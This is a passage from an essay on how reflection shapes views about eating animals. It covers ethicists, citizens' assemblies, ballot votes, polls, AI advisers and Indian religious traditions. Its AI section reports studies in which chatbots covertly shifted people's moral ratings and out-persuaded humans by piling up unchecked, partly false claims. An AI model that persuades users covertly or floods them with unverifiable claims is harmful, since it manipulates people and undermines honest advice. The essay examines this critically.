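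The question about dinner is probably a better guide to behaviour than the one about weekly meals, because a specific meal is harder to misremember or misreport. People who said they ate mammals only once a week should have eaten them at dinner on at most one evening in seven (14%), but 21% of them reported doing so the previous evening. The questions also ignored chickens and fish, so a professor who swapped beef for chicken would have appeared to eat less meat.

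Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, review several studies like this one and conclude that ethicists behave no better on average than other professors. They see this as a challenge to the idea that reasoning does much to change behaviour. But the ethicists' behaviour does not show that their opinions are insincere. Of those who condemned eating meat, 27% had eaten it the evening before, compared with 52% of the others.

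Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there also expressed stricter views without behaving better overall, but they were more likely than other professors to be vegetarian. Meat therefore seems to be an exception, perhaps because arguments against eating it lead more directly to a specific action than, for example, arguments for being a better daughter.

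### Expertise, selection or fashion

Ethicists could be more opposed to eating meat because they know more about the arguments. The PhilPapers results give this some support. Among specialists in applied ethics, the field that includes the ethics of eating animals, 41% of those who picked one of the three main answers thought eating meat was permissible, compared with 55% of other philosophers. Specialists in normative ethics, who study general theories of right and wrong, differed much less from the rest, with about 49% rejecting eating meat, compared with 45% of all respondents.

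But people also choose their specialism. In the same survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Most of the specialists were probably religious before they chose the subject, and hardly anyone attributes the gap to their having seen better evidence. A student who already worries about pigs has a similar reason to choose applied ethics. Among the professors Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed, the larger gap was between philosophers who do not specialise in ethics (45%) and professors in other departments (19%). Something about philosophy in general seems to matter, whether it is the training, the company, or the kind of person who applies.

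The age pattern is harder to reconcile with the idea that long reflection leads to concern for animals. Older philosophers have had decades more to consider the arguments, but younger ones were more likely to favor veganism in principle (the correlation between birth year and that answer was 0.27). No other answer in the survey had a stronger published link with age. Younger philosophers may have better access to good vegan food and more friends who eat it. Or the arguments may persuade people mainly when they first encounter them, before they have decades of eating meat to justify. Women were also less likely than men to accept eating meat.

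Fashion and reflection can also overlap. Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and philosophers born later entered a profession that had already debated it. If a view spreads because people find the arguments for it hard to answer, a single survey that compares age groups cannot distinguish it from a fashion. The PhilPapers survey did not ask about meat in 2009, so it cannot show how individuals' views on meat changed. On most of the questions it did repeat, the answers of those who took part both times shifted by less than two percentage points in eleven years.

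A survey in a country where philosophers seldom encounter Singer's arguments would better test whether their views on animals follow fashion. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) sent the questionnaire to 4,482 professors in mainland China, but only 368 (8%) answered. Those who did may have been unusually interested in ethics, which has to be ruled out for the comparison to work.

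### Citizens who deliberate

Choosing people by lot removes much of the selection problem. In 2023, the German parliament set up a citizens' assembly on nutrition. Officials invited about 20,000 people at random, a little over 2,000 said they were interested, and a lottery picked 160 who matched the population in age, education, region and share of vegetarians. The members met over three weekends and in several online sessions, heard from scientists, and delivered nine recommendations in early 2024.

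Two of the assembly's nine recommendations were mainly about animals. One was for a compulsory state label showing shoppers how an animal had lived, from birth to slaughter, and the other was for a levy on consumers to help farmers pay for better conditions. The top recommendation was free lunches for all children in schools and nurseries. Others concerned energy drinks, food waste and food inspections. The assembly did not recommend ending factory farming or set a target for eating less meat.

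This is about what we would expect from people who cared a little about animals and would pay a bit more so that pigs could live better. However, parliament had asked the citizens about food policy in general, including what the state should leave to private choice, and they had only a few months to cover school meals, labels, taxes and waste. We can't conclude that they considered closing factory farms and decided against it.

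Other assemblies have gone further on meat, but for the sake of the climate. In 2020, the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK backed a cut of 20–40% in the amount of meat and dairy people eat, to be achieved through information and voluntary change. In 2017, 89% of members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly supported a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming, which come largely from cattle. Ordinary people can therefore recommend measures that would burden them or anger farmers. But a tax on farming emissions would favour chicken over beef, so it could put more animals on factory farms.

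A later Irish assembly on biodiversity loss recommended giving nature legal rights in the constitution. Its members were thinking of species and ecosystems. Such rights might protect a river from pollution without helping a deer that starves beside it. No national assembly seems to have been asked directly whether factory farming should end, or whether people owe anything to individual wild animals.

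### Votes on cages, farms and slaughterhouses

Voters have faced the question about farming more squarely, though without the months of discussion. The table shows five votes, with approximate results.

| Vote | What the proposal would do | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 12, 2018 | Require more space for hens, pigs and calves, and ban sales of products that fall short | 63% | 37% |
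| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming within 25 years | 37% | 63% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% | 64% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ban large livestock farms within three years | 15% | 85% |
| Berkeley, California, 2024 | Ban factory farms in a city that had none | about 60% | about 40% |

Voters seem to want farms to treat animals better but not to close. California's law bans cages for laying hens and crates in which a sow cannot turn around. It also covers meat and eggs from other states, so Californians could not simply move the suffering elsewhere. A similar measure in Massachusetts won 78% of the vote in 2016. Yet when California first voted on cages, in 2008, nearly all the eggs in its shops came from caged hens, so many people who voted against cages must have been buying those eggs.

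Those voters' ballots may be closer than their purchases to what they would want on reflection, though one can also see the voters as hypocrites. A shopper who pays extra for eggs changes the lives of a few hens, whereas a voter helps change the rules for millions of hens and knows that everyone else will pay too. Voting also makes people think about cages, which they can avoid doing in the shop.

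The defeats are harder to interpret than they look in the table. Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have required all farm animals, including those raised for imported food, to be kept to at least Swiss organic standards. Only one canton, the city of Basel, voted in favour. But Switzerland had banned battery cages thirty years earlier and already limited the number of animals per farm, and the government told voters that its laws were among the strictest in the world. Someone who wanted to abolish the farms that supply most Americans could still have thought Swiss farms were good enough.

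In Denver, the ban would have closed a lamb slaughterhouse with about 160 workers. Ranchers could have sent the lambs to another city, so even a voter who cared deeply about lambs might have seen no point in the ban. The same day, Denver also rejected a ban on selling fur, by about 58% to 42%, although almost nobody needs fur. In both Denver and Sonoma, farm groups and businesses spent far more than the campaigners, and opponents in Sonoma could point to dairy farms that local families had run for generations.

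The most revealing comparison is between Berkeley and Sonoma, which are about an hour's drive apart and both vote heavily for Democrats. The ban passed easily in Berkeley, where it would close nothing, but lost by 70 points in Sonoma, where it threatened neighbours' livelihoods. Berkeley is also unusually radical, so the threat to livelihoods is not the only difference. Still, the result fits the idea that people accept arguments about animals more readily when acceptance demands little of them.

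### Whether people grasp what they endorse

Opinion polls suggest much more radical views than these votes do. In 2017, the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation that studies how moral concern expands, surveyed about 1,100 US adults. It reported that 49% supported a ban on factory farming, 47% a ban on slaughterhouses and 33% a ban on all animal farming. Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* reports that about 40% also said they would be at least somewhat likely to join a demonstration against factory farming if a friend asked them. Many of them probably overstated their willingness, since a turnout on that scale would be among the largest in American history.

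Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray, of Oklahoma State University, doubted the figure for slaughterhouses, so in 2018 they asked a new sample the same questions and got nearly the same answers. They then asked the people who supported a ban whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where animals are killed for meat, and that without them they could not eat meat. Some admitted that they had not. The true number was probably higher, since few people like to admit ignorance to a stranger.

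The Sentience Institute's questions also encouraged agreement, because they asked how far people agreed with a statement, such as one in favour of a ban, and many respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. When Rethink Priorities later used more balanced wording and asked people to explain their answers, fewer than one in five supported a ban on slaughterhouses.

The Sentience Institute repeated its survey in October 2020 with 1,113 adults. Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020* summarises the answers, many of which are difficult to combine:

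- 50.7% supported radical changes such as banning factory farming, but 62.2% believed that farmers treat animals well.
- 80.1% said that the meat and dairy they consumed came from animals who had been treated humanely, though about 99% of American farm animals live on factory farms.
- 35.6% wanted an end to all animal farming, but 95.5% thought that eating animals is a personal choice.

The two shares in the last pair add up to 131%, so at least 31% of the sample must have given both answers. That is nearly nine in ten of those who wanted to end animal farming. A few might have had lab-grown meat in mind, but most had probably agreed with two appealing statements without noticing that acting on one would take away the choice the other protects.

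Better information would correct these mistakes, but it would not move everyone in the same direction. A woman who learned that her bacon did not come from a happy pig might become more willing to ban factory farming, but less willing if she also learned that a ban would double the price of the bacon. Idealized reflection would supply both facts, and the polls do not show which would matter more to her. Education does not seem to be a reliable guide either, since better-educated respondents were more likely to support plant-based and cultivated meat but no more likely to oppose animal farming.

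Vinding takes a more hopeful view of the polls. He thinks that most people care about animals but do not realise how many others do. He compares them to young Saudi men, most of whom privately approve of women working but will not say so until they learn that other men agree. He expects that publicising people's concern for animals would embolden them to act on it. Not knowing that others agree may keep people quiet at dinner, but it cannot explain the votes in Denver or Switzerland, where ballots were secret and voters who wanted to close the farms had no reason to hide it.

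### How much concern survives deliberation

Almost nobody in any of these groups defends indifference to animals. In a 2015 Gallup poll that Vinding cites, 32% of Americans said animals deserve exactly the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, 62% said they deserve some protection, and only 3% said they do not need much protection from harm. Large majorities vote against cages, and the German assembly wanted consumers to pay for better barns. More thought seems unlikely to make people care less, unless it converts them to a theory like Carruthers's.

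Support for strong concern is much harder to measure. The 32% in the Gallup poll must include millions of people who eat chicken every week, so it can't be taken literally. The Swiss vote is better evidence, because the voters had heard both sides in a national campaign and knew that a yes could raise their food prices. The 37% who voted yes were a large minority, but only about half of the electorate took part, so fewer than one in five eligible voters chose to end factory farming.

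At least 40% of philosophers think it is wrong to eat meat at all, which is a stricter view than the Swiss campaigners held. If expertise explains the difference, the public could move a long way in the same direction after more reflection, but it may hardly move if philosophers were unusual people to begin with. The German assembly is some evidence that the public might hardly move, because its members were ordinary people who deliberated for months and asked for labels and a levy. However, nobody had asked them to decide whether the farms should exist.

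Even the philosophers are far from agreement. A procedure that required nearly everyone's support would not close animal farms based on either group's views. One that weighted people's views by how strongly they felt might, but ethicists who condemn eating beef and still eat it would add little support.

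## Reflection with the help of AI systems

Members of the German citizens' assembly could question scientists and argue with one another for months before they voted on farm animals. Few people will ever get that chance, but hundreds of millions already talk to AI chatbots every week. A chatbot can explain what researchers know about pain in fish and answer one objection after another. If people used chatbots to work out their own views, they could reflect on animals for much longer than a leaflet or a single class allows.

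### What an adviser could do

An AI adviser could correct some common false beliefs about animals. It could also point out when a person's opinions conflict. For example, if someone wants to end all animal farming but thinks that eating animals is a personal choice, it could ask whether a neighbour should be free to go on farming pigs. It could argue the other side too, for example by presenting Carruthers's case to a student who had read only Rachels.

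Giubilini and Savulescu hope that their artificial moral advisor, which would work from the user's own principles, would help people reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles fit her judgements about particular cases. The equilibrium is narrow if she has only made her existing views consistent, and wide if she has also considered rival theories and the arguments for them.

Suppose a user tells the advisor that needless cruelty is wrong and that she wants to spend as little as possible on food, then asks which eggs to buy. The advisor could tell her that the cheapest eggs come from caged hens and ask which principle matters more to her. If she chose thrift, it would recommend the cheap eggs, and her views would be consistent. An advisor that aimed at a wide equilibrium would also introduce her to Singer and Carruthers, but its designers would have to decide which theories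 to present and how much time to give each.

Giubilini and Savulescu also want the adviser to keep the benefits of intuition and emotion without the biases and prejudices. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) similarly want AI to help correct ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, and they develop their method through the example of deciding which patients should get a kidney transplant. With animals, ignorance and confusion are fairly easy to recognise, but Singer and Williams disagree about whether putting humans first is a bias. An adviser would steer users toward Singer's view if its designers treated putting humans first as a prejudice, and would leave them with Williams's if they treated it as a reasonable loyalty, and in either case the designers could say they had only corrected mistakes.

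AI systems might also simulate long deliberation. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) uses AI agents in place of people in conversations about eating less meat. A person could read many such debates before joining a real one. But a simulated meat-eater's replies are only the model's predictions of what a real one would say, and errors in those predictions could compound over a long simulated debate.

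### Conversations about meat

In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, Karakaş and Jaeger (2025) asked 101 people about meat before and after a brief, open-ended conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is necessary and natural, but no less likely to think it normal or nice. This is roughly what one would expect if the conversation worked by giving reasons. Whether people need meat is largely a factual question, so reasons can change their minds about it, but reasons won't change how meat tastes.

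The researchers compared participants' answers only with their own earlier answers. Without a control group that chatted about something else, it is hard to know how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The study also measured attitudes, which changed more easily than food choices in the trials of classes and leaflets.

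Two smaller pieces of work show how hard it is to design a good test. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 33 people chatted with GPT-4 or a human persuader while pretending to consider whether to go vegan, buy an electric car or go to graduate school. Because they were only pretending, the people discussing veganism had nothing to give up. Kaplan (2025), in *Experiment testing communication styles of Melanie Joy vs. Gary Francione*, summarises a master's thesis by Antonia Gefahrt, who randomly assigned 216 people to one of two messages from animal advocates, calling for either an immediate end to all use of animals or gradual change. The comparison may help campaigners, but both groups heard a case for animals, so it can't show what people would think after hearing both sides.

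For *Wild Narratives* (2024), researchers built chatbots that speak from an animal's perspective and randomly assigned 240 people to talk to one of eight versions. A chatbot that spoke for hens would not necessarily give them a voice, because its designers and training data would determine what it said. An egg company, for example, could build one that said it was content.

### How well AI persuades

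An adviser can change people's minds without helping them think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far the human persuaders shifted people's ratings compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further the AI shifted them than the humans did.

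| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

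The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing when their partner's claims were false.

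Some of the change could still come from learning, since an ideal observer would also know many facts. But someone who hears 37 claims about hens in 15 minutes can't check them, and would probably be just as impressed if a third of them were false.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

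### Moving people in both directions

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot covertly tried to change people's moral ratings, and the average moved in the direction it pushed. Among the 26 people whose low ratings it tried to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it tried to lower ratings, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral questions.

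The study had only 53 participants, and people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one later anyway. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the comparison stories started near the middle of the scale, where this drift would be hard to see.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found a similar effect in an experiment closer to moral advice. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with an adviser that reasoned from rules or one that reasoned from consequences. Each group moved toward its adviser's principles. The groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in reliance on rules and about 1.0 in reliance on consequences, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.5 and 0.7. These effects are large, but people were judging the same dilemmas they had discussed.

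Neither adviser dealt with animals, but a person's general principles affect what she concludes about them. If she learned to add up consequences, she might start to worry about the billions of chickens on farms. However, Lyu and colleagues define the consequence-based view as maximising well-being "within society", so an adviser would have to decide whether society includes chickens.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) conclude, as their title states, that "People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly." But a person who resists some of an AI adviser's advice can still end up with the views it promotes.

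### Telling persuasion from reflection

If reflection has changed someone's mind, she should usually still endorse the change after she hears the best reply to it and learns how her adviser worked. The participants who talked to the hidden ethics coach would have good reason not to endorse theirs. Someone who learns that a chatbot argued for leniency only because she rated a story 7 rather than 3 is much like someone who learns that a pill made her believe baobabs are native to Australia.

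A more demanding test would use two equally skilled advisers, one arguing for ending factory farming and the other for putting humans first. Researchers would randomly choose which adviser each person met first, then have everyone talk to the other. Suppose people start at an average of 50 on a 100-point scale of support for closing the farms, and the first conversation moves one group to 62 and the other to 38.

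| Average after both conversations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 50 in both groups | The two cases cancel out |
| 62 for those who met the animals' advocate last, 38 for the others | People follow whoever spoke last |
| 62 for those who met the animals' advocate first, 38 for the others | People defend the first view they adopt |
| 58 in both groups | The case for animals is stronger, at least as these advisers put it |

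Even the last result could mislead. The case for animals includes many facts about cages, beak trimming and the number of animals killed, whereas Williams's case for loyalty to humans relies on hardly any. If people respond to the number of claims, the adviser arguing for animals would have an advantage that has little to do with which argument is better. Researchers could reduce this problem by limiting both advisers to the same number of claims. They could also ask people to explain each side's case in their own words, and ask for their opinion again a year later. A change of opinion that persisted under these conditions would not prove that idealized reflection would lead to the same view, but it would be much better evidence than a change right after one conversation.

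### How training could fix the endpoint

An AI adviser can favor one side without being told to. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* reports how models continued statements about killing, processing or eating animals. Their continuations were neutral or approving 54.9% of the time on average for pigs, cows and chickens, while they objected 78.7% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. They also used euphemisms in 67% of their answers about farmed animals, compared with 13% for the others. Companies have since replaced several of these models, so newer ones may behave differently.

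The models probably picked up this distinction from people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a constitution describing how they should think and behave. In it, Anthropic writes that it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because Claude's training relies so heavily on human text. Most of that text comes from societies that eat pigs but not dolphins.

Companies can also unintentionally change how models describe animals. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models that companies had trained for safety, which includes discouraging them from claiming to be conscious. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes a model claiming consciousness from one denying it, and strengthened it. They then asked the models to rate from 0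 to 10 how much mind various things have, and compared the answers with those of 500 Americans.

| What the models rated | Ordinary models | Models altered to claim consciousness | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.0 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Technology | 1.9 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

The ordinary models attributed much less mind to animals than people do, though they agreed with people about technology. Removing the effect of safety training, without directly changing claims about consciousness, also raised the rating for animals, to 5.6. An adviser based on an ordinary model might therefore understate what pigs feel because its developers wanted to stop it from making claims about itself.

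The altered models are not better guides to animals, since they attributed nearly as much mind to machines as to pigs. Kim and colleagues also say they have not shown that the models' claims about their own consciousness cause the other changes. They cite a 2025 argument by Tse, Moret and others that the usual methods of giving AI systems human values leave out animals entirely, and that chatbots could therefore spread harmful attitudes toward them.

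Some people are deliberately trying to change models' views of animals. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), from the group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, examines which features of training text shift a model's reasoning about animal welfare. Meat producers could use the same methods. If people relied on AI advisers with different training, their views could diverge as they reflected. If everyone relied on the same adviser, their agreement would be weak evidence of what they would have concluded without it.

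### Neutral advisers and the status quo

One response is to keep AI advisers from taking sides. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains OpenAI's guidelines for its models, says that the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the 2024 guidelines, whose defaults included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind." Neither default mentions animals, but both would apply to a conversation about eating them.

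The persuasion experiments strengthen this case. A company that was sure eating meat is wrong could move a great many people toward its view, and so could a company that was sure animals don't matter. Many of those people would not notice the influence, and false claims would persuade them about as well as true ones.

But a neutral adviser usually takes its idea of neutrality from the opinions around it. In Aristotle's Athens, an adviser that avoided changing anyone's mind would have helped its users manage their slaves. Today, a chatbot that gives a chicken recipe without comment but refuses one for dolphin is following custom. Presenting both sides does not remove the problem, because someone has to choose the sides. Presenting both sides also may not be what earns people's trust. *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat* (Ou, Ho and Wijaya, 2025) found that people considered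 two-sided corrections more credible when the chatbot seemed to be an expert.

A good compromise might be an AI adviser that stays neutral about conclusions but questions everyone's reasons equally hard. It would ask a meat-eater why pigs should be treated differently from dogs, and a vegan why a hen's pain should count as much as a child's. It would also answer factual questions accurately, even when the answers were uncomfortable. An adviser that brought up battery cages whenever someone asked for an omelette recipe would be worse, because it would be persuading by repetition and many users would switch to another one.

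This would work best for people who want to reflect. The shopper who wants to avoid eggs from caged hens could ask the adviser to warn her about them. Someone who would rather not know how farms treat animals could tell the same adviser never to mention the subject.

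## Jain, Buddhist and Hindu nonviolence toward animals

People in India have been arguing about harm to animals for at least 2,500 years. Jains, Buddhists and Hindus all praise ahimsa, Sanskrit for not harming living beings. All three religions also teach karma, the idea that people's actions come back to them, often in a later life, and rebirth, the idea that a person can return as an animal and an animal as a person. Anyone who believes this has reason to spare a goat, because killing it may bring him a painful rebirth and the goat may once have been his mother. These reasons never come up in Huemer's dialogues.

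### Jain rules for monks and laypeople

Jains have taken ahimsa, or nonviolence, furthest. Their oldest surviving scripture, the *Acaranga Sutra*, presents the teachings of Mahavira, an ascetic who probably lived in the fifth century BCE. According to the Diversity Reading List's *Āyāraṃgasutta*, the scripture's first book dates from the fifth or fourth century BCE. Monks re-edited the text around 454 CE, and the Digambaras, one of the two main Jain sects, do not accept the surviving version. That version presents nonviolence as an eternal law that forbids killing, abusing, tormenting or driving away any living creature.

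The *Acaranga Sutra* gives an argument for this law. In the text, some Brahmins (Hindu priests) and ascetics claim to have examined the question from every side and found nothing wrong with killing living beings. The sutra tells Jains to ask them whether they find pain pleasant or unpleasant and, if they answer honestly, to reply that every other living being finds it unpleasant too. This appeal to consistency is much like V's and does not mention rebirth. Like V's, it doesn't explain why the goat's pain gives an opponent a reason to act.

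Jains believe that earth, water, fire, air and plants contain life, as animals do. The *Acaranga Sutra*, in Hermann Jacobi's 1884 translation, lists animals from elephants, cows and birds to worms, lice and ants. Later Jain writers ranked all these beings by how many senses they have.

| Senses | Which senses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | Touch | Plants, and beings in earth, water, fire and air |
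| Two | Touch and taste | Worms |
| Three | Touch, taste and smell | Ants, lice |
| Four | All but hearing | Bees, flies |
| Five | All five | Fish, birds, cattle, humans |

In Jainism, harming a being with more senses is worse, so its ranking of living beings is a little like Kagan's hierarchy of moral status. But Jains think that a plant has a soul just as a person does, and that the same soul can be a plant in one life and a person in another.

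Monks and nuns must try to harm none of these beings. In the first great vow in Jacobi's *Jaina Sutras*, they renounce killing any being, large or small, moving or not, and causing or approving of killing by others. A monk must inspect his food and drink, and Jacobi's translation includes a rule about setting down begging utensils carefully to avoid crushing anything. An encyclopedia entry on the *Acharanga Sutra* also lists bans on digging, bathing, walking in the rain, lighting or putting out fires, and stepping on plants.

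A farmer or a cook could not live like this, so laypeople take smaller vows. They must not deliberately kill beings with two or more senses, and they should limit the harm they do to beings with only one. Jain teachers allow for some unintended harm in cooking, earning a living and self-defence. Many Jains went into trade, partly because ploughing kills so many small animals. The monks depend on this leniency, because they may not light fires and have to live on food that other people have cooked.

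Jain communities also run shelters, called panjrapoles, for old, injured and unwanted animals, and a few have had rooms for insects. Because Jains reject killing, the staff usually let a dying animal die naturally, even if it is in pain. Someone applying Singer's principle would often want a vet to euthanize it.

### Buddhists for and against meat

The Buddha, a contemporary of Mahavira who lived in the same part of northern India, told his followers not to kill animals but let monks eat meat. In a discourse to his physician Jivaka, published in English by the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, he answers the accusation that he knowingly eats animals killed for him. He says that a monk should not eat meat if he has seen, heard or suspected that the animal was killed for him. The translators' note to the discourse, *Sutta 55*, confirms that the Buddha did not require monks to be vegetarians.

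This rule makes sense for beggars, because a monk who accepts a spoonful of chicken that a family has already cooked for its own dinner causes no extra death. A supermarket shopper also has no reason to suspect that anyone killed a chicken for her in particular, but her money helps pay for the next one. Read literally, the rule lets her buy the chicken, though the reason behind the rule seems to count against buying it.

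Later Buddhists saw the difficulty. The Lankavatara Sutra belongs to Mahayana, a branch of Buddhism that developed centuries after the Buddha's death and now predominates in East Asia and Tibet. In its chapter on meat, which Suzuki (1932) translated into English in *Lankavatara Sutra*, the Buddha condemns eating meat altogether. In Suzuki's version, people should love all beings as if each were an only child. The Buddha also argues that every animal has at some time been one's relative, and that if nobody ate meat, nobody would kill animals for it. The argument about demand doesn't depend on rebirth, and V makes the same argument about paying for other people's wrongdoing. The chapter also gives more self-interested reasons. In Busong's version (2025), from the Chinese, meat-eaters destroy the seed of compassion in themselves and trap living beings in the cycle of birth and death.

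Historians doubt that the Buddha spoke the words of the Lankavatara Sutra, but the Tibetan writers in *The Faults of Meat*, a collection of works on vegetarianism, accepted them as authentic. Two groups of careful people trying to follow the same teacher therefore reached opposite rules about meat, and each attributed its rule to him.

Buddhist diets vary widely by region. Chinese monks and nuns are vegetarians, partly because the sixth-century emperor Wu of Liang, a devout Buddhist, pressed the rule on them, and monasteries in Korea and Vietnam mostly follow it too. Japanese monks were supposed to avoid meat until 1872, when the government permitted it, and most now eat it. In Thailand, Sri Lanka and Myanmar, where the older discourses have more authority, monks generally accept meat and most laypeople eat it. Tibetans traditionally ate a lot of meat because few crops grow at that altitude,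 though some lamas campaigned against it. Buddhists in several of these countries have left much of the slaughtering to Muslims or to people of low status, so they follow the rule against killing themselves while the animals are still killed.

Around 250 BCE the emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent, turned some of these ideas into policy and had them carved on rocks and pillars. He wrote that his kitchens had once killed many thousands of animals a day, that they now killed two peacocks and sometimes a deer, and that even this would stop. Other edicts provide medical care for animals, protect a long list of species, and ban the slaughter of mothers with young, but they do not ban eating meat. In one of his last edicts, Ashoka judged that persuading people had achieved far more than regulating them. This is an early opinion on whether concern for animals comes from persuasion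 or compulsion, though he had no way of measuring the difference and was hardly a neutral judge.

### Hindu sacrifice, the Laws of Manu and the cow

The early Hindu scriptures, the Vedas, often describe animal sacrifice. B. R. Ambedkar, who came from a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable, collected much of the evidence in *The Untouchables* (1948). Priests sacrificed horses, bulls and cows to the gods. Hosts killed cows for important guests so often that one word for a guest meant "cow-killer". Ambedkar quotes the sage Yajnavalkya's reply when urged not to eat beef, "I, for one, eat it, provided that it is tender."

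The *Manusmriti*, or *Laws of Manu*, a law book from about two thousand years ago, contains both sides of the dispute within a few dozen verses:

- The creator made some animals to eat and others to be eaten, so eating permitted animals is no sin.
- Eating meat is right at a sacrifice, but doing it on other occasions is fit for demons.
- Anyone who eats meat unlawfully will be eaten by his victims after death.
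- The person who allows the killing, the butcher, the seller, the buyer, the cook and the eater are all slayers of the animal.
- Someone who never eats meat earns as much merit as someone who performs a horse sacrifice every year for a century.
- There is no sin in eating meat, though giving it up brings great rewards.

In *History of Vegetarianism and Cow Veneration in India* (2010, first published in German in 1962), the German scholar Ludwig Alsdorf argued that the contradictions arose because the rules date from different periods. He thought that the oldest rules only listed which animals people could eat, later ones limited meat to sacrifices, and the latest demanded complete vegetarianism. He also thought that the early Buddhists and Jains had condemned killing for food but not eating meat as such. Some Jain scholars strongly dispute this about their own monks. If Alsdorf is right,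 moral thought in India moved over many centuries toward greater concern for animals. But Manu contains both the old verses and the new ones, so later Hindus could quote whichever they liked. The Hindu American Foundation says that Hindu scriptures praise a vegetarian diet but have never required it of everyone.

Most Hindus came to oppose killing cows. In *Why did the Brahmins become vegetarian?*, an extract from his book, Ambedkar asks why priests who had once sacrificed cows began to worship them. He rejects the idea that they had come to believe in rebirth, because the Brihadaranyaka Upanishad, an early philosophical scripture, teaches rebirth yet advises parents who want a learned son to eat rice cooked with bull's flesh. He thinks the Brahmins were competing with the Buddhists, whom farmers admired for opposing the sacrifice of cattle they needed. In his account, the Brahmins gave up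 beef and then went further than Buddhist monks by giving up all meat.

Ambedkar thought this change also did great harm to people. On his account, some poor Buddhists living outside the villages went on eating the meat of dead cows, and the Brahmins made them untouchable for it. He admits he has no direct evidence that they were Buddhists, and the publisher of *Beef, Brahmins, and Broken Men*, an annotated selection from the book, describes his history as speculative at times. His point about the Upanishad is stronger, because it shows that people could believe in rebirth and still eat beef. Alsdorf guessed instead that ahimsa came from the Indus civilisation, which flourished long before the Vedas, but H.-P. Schmidt objected that archaeologists have found plenty of animal bones in its cities.

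### Who is vegetarian in India now

For *Religion and food* (2021), Pew Research Center asked 29,999 Indian adults whether they were vegetarian and let them define the term. Natrajan and Jacob (2018), in *‘Provincialising’ Vegetarianism*, used two older government surveys with questions about particular foods. The National Sample Survey (2011–12) counted people whose households had eaten no meat, fish or eggs for 30 days. The National Family Health Survey (2005–06) counted people who said they never ate these foods.

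| Religion | Pew, 2019–20 | National Sample Survey, 2011–12 | National Family Health Survey, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jains | 92% | 98% | 95% |
| Sikhs | 59% | 79% | 53% |
| Hindus | 44% | 42% | 28% |
| Buddhists | 25% | 22% | 7% |
| Christians | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Muslims | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| All Indians | 39% | 37% | 25% |

Pew's figure for Jains comes from only 109 people, but all three surveys agree about Jains. Hindus' answers depend heavily on the question asked. Natrajan and Jacob believe that people hide their meat-eating from interviewers because vegetarians have higher status, and that the true share of vegetarians in India is nearer 20%. More recent rounds of the family health survey also suggest a lower figure. In 2019–21, about 17% of men and 29% of women aged 15 to 49 said they never ate fish, chicken or meat. Four years earlier, about 22% of men said so.

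Region influences whether Indians are vegetarian at least as much as scripture does. In Pew's survey, 71% of Hindus in the north called themselves vegetarian, compared with 18% in the east, although both groups have the same sacred books. Natrajan and Jacob point out that the founder of Sikhism, Guru Nanak, explicitly rejected vegetarianism, yet most Sikhs are vegetarians. Most of India's Buddhists are not vegetarians, probably in part because many descend from people of Ambedkar's caste who followed him into Buddhism in 1956.

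### Three traditions or one

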